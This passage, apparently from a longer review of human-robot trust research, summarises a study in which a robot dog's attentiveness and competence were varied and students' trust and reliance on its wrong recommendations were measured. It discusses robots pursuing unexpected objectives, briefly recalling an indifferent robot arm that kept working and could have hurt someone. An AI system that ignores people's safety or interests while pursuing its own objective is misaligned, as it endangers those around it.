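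Kox and colleagues (2025) compared these two readings directly, in a task where a robot or human partner was supposed to detect risks but failed either by error or by choice. According to Violette and colleagues' summary, the two kinds of failure differed only in how benevolent the partner seemed. This is relevant to agents with unexpected objectives, because a robot that leaves something out because it has no weight in the robot's objective has failed by choice in this sense. People appear to think worse of such a robot's intentions, but not of its ability.

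### A robot dog that paid attention

Good intentions, or the appearance of them, can also make up for poor performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students each take turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for ten hidden cubes. Five of the cubes carried symbols needed to decipher a two-word message. A hidden operator made the dog either good or bad at finding these useful cubes. During the student's turns, the dog either followed along, hopping at each success and lowering its head at each disappointment, or kept its distance and did not react. If the groups were equal, 20 students experienced each of the four combinations.

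Afterwards, each student solved nine visual puzzles. For each puzzle, the dog recommended an answer by standing next to it, and five of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers measured reliance by counting how often the student chose the same wrong answer as the dog. They also asked how much the student trusted the dog's ability.

This time, both trust and reliance were lower for the dog that had searched badly and ignored its partner, and about equally high for the other three. The effect of attentiveness therefore depended on competence, both for reliance (p = .035) and, more clearly, for trust (p < .001). The difference in reliance between the two incompetent dogs was borderline (p = .05). In interviews, 68% of those who had met the attentive but incompetent dog said they trusted it highly, compared with 30% for the inattentive one. One student said the dog was like them because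 they didn't always get it right either.

The competent dog that kept its distance is more relevant than the incompetent dog, which was failing at its task rather than pursuing an unexpected objective. It searched without regard for its partner, yet people trusted its ability as much as that of the dog that celebrated with them. Inattentive dogs in general received less emotional trust, averaging 2.4 out of 7 compared with 3.5 for attentive ones. But indifference alone did not make the dog seem unreliable, probably because every cube it found helped them both. The arm that kept going at the sandwich table was also indifferent, but it could have hurt someone.

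A robot that responds to people shows that it has noticed them, which was useful for the cyclist in Austin to know about Google's hesitant car. But a robot dog's celebratory hop is no evidence that it can solve puzzles. The students followed the attentive dog's wrong answers about as often as those of a dog that had searched well, even though they had seen the attentive dog make mistakes and the researchers had warned them to expect more.
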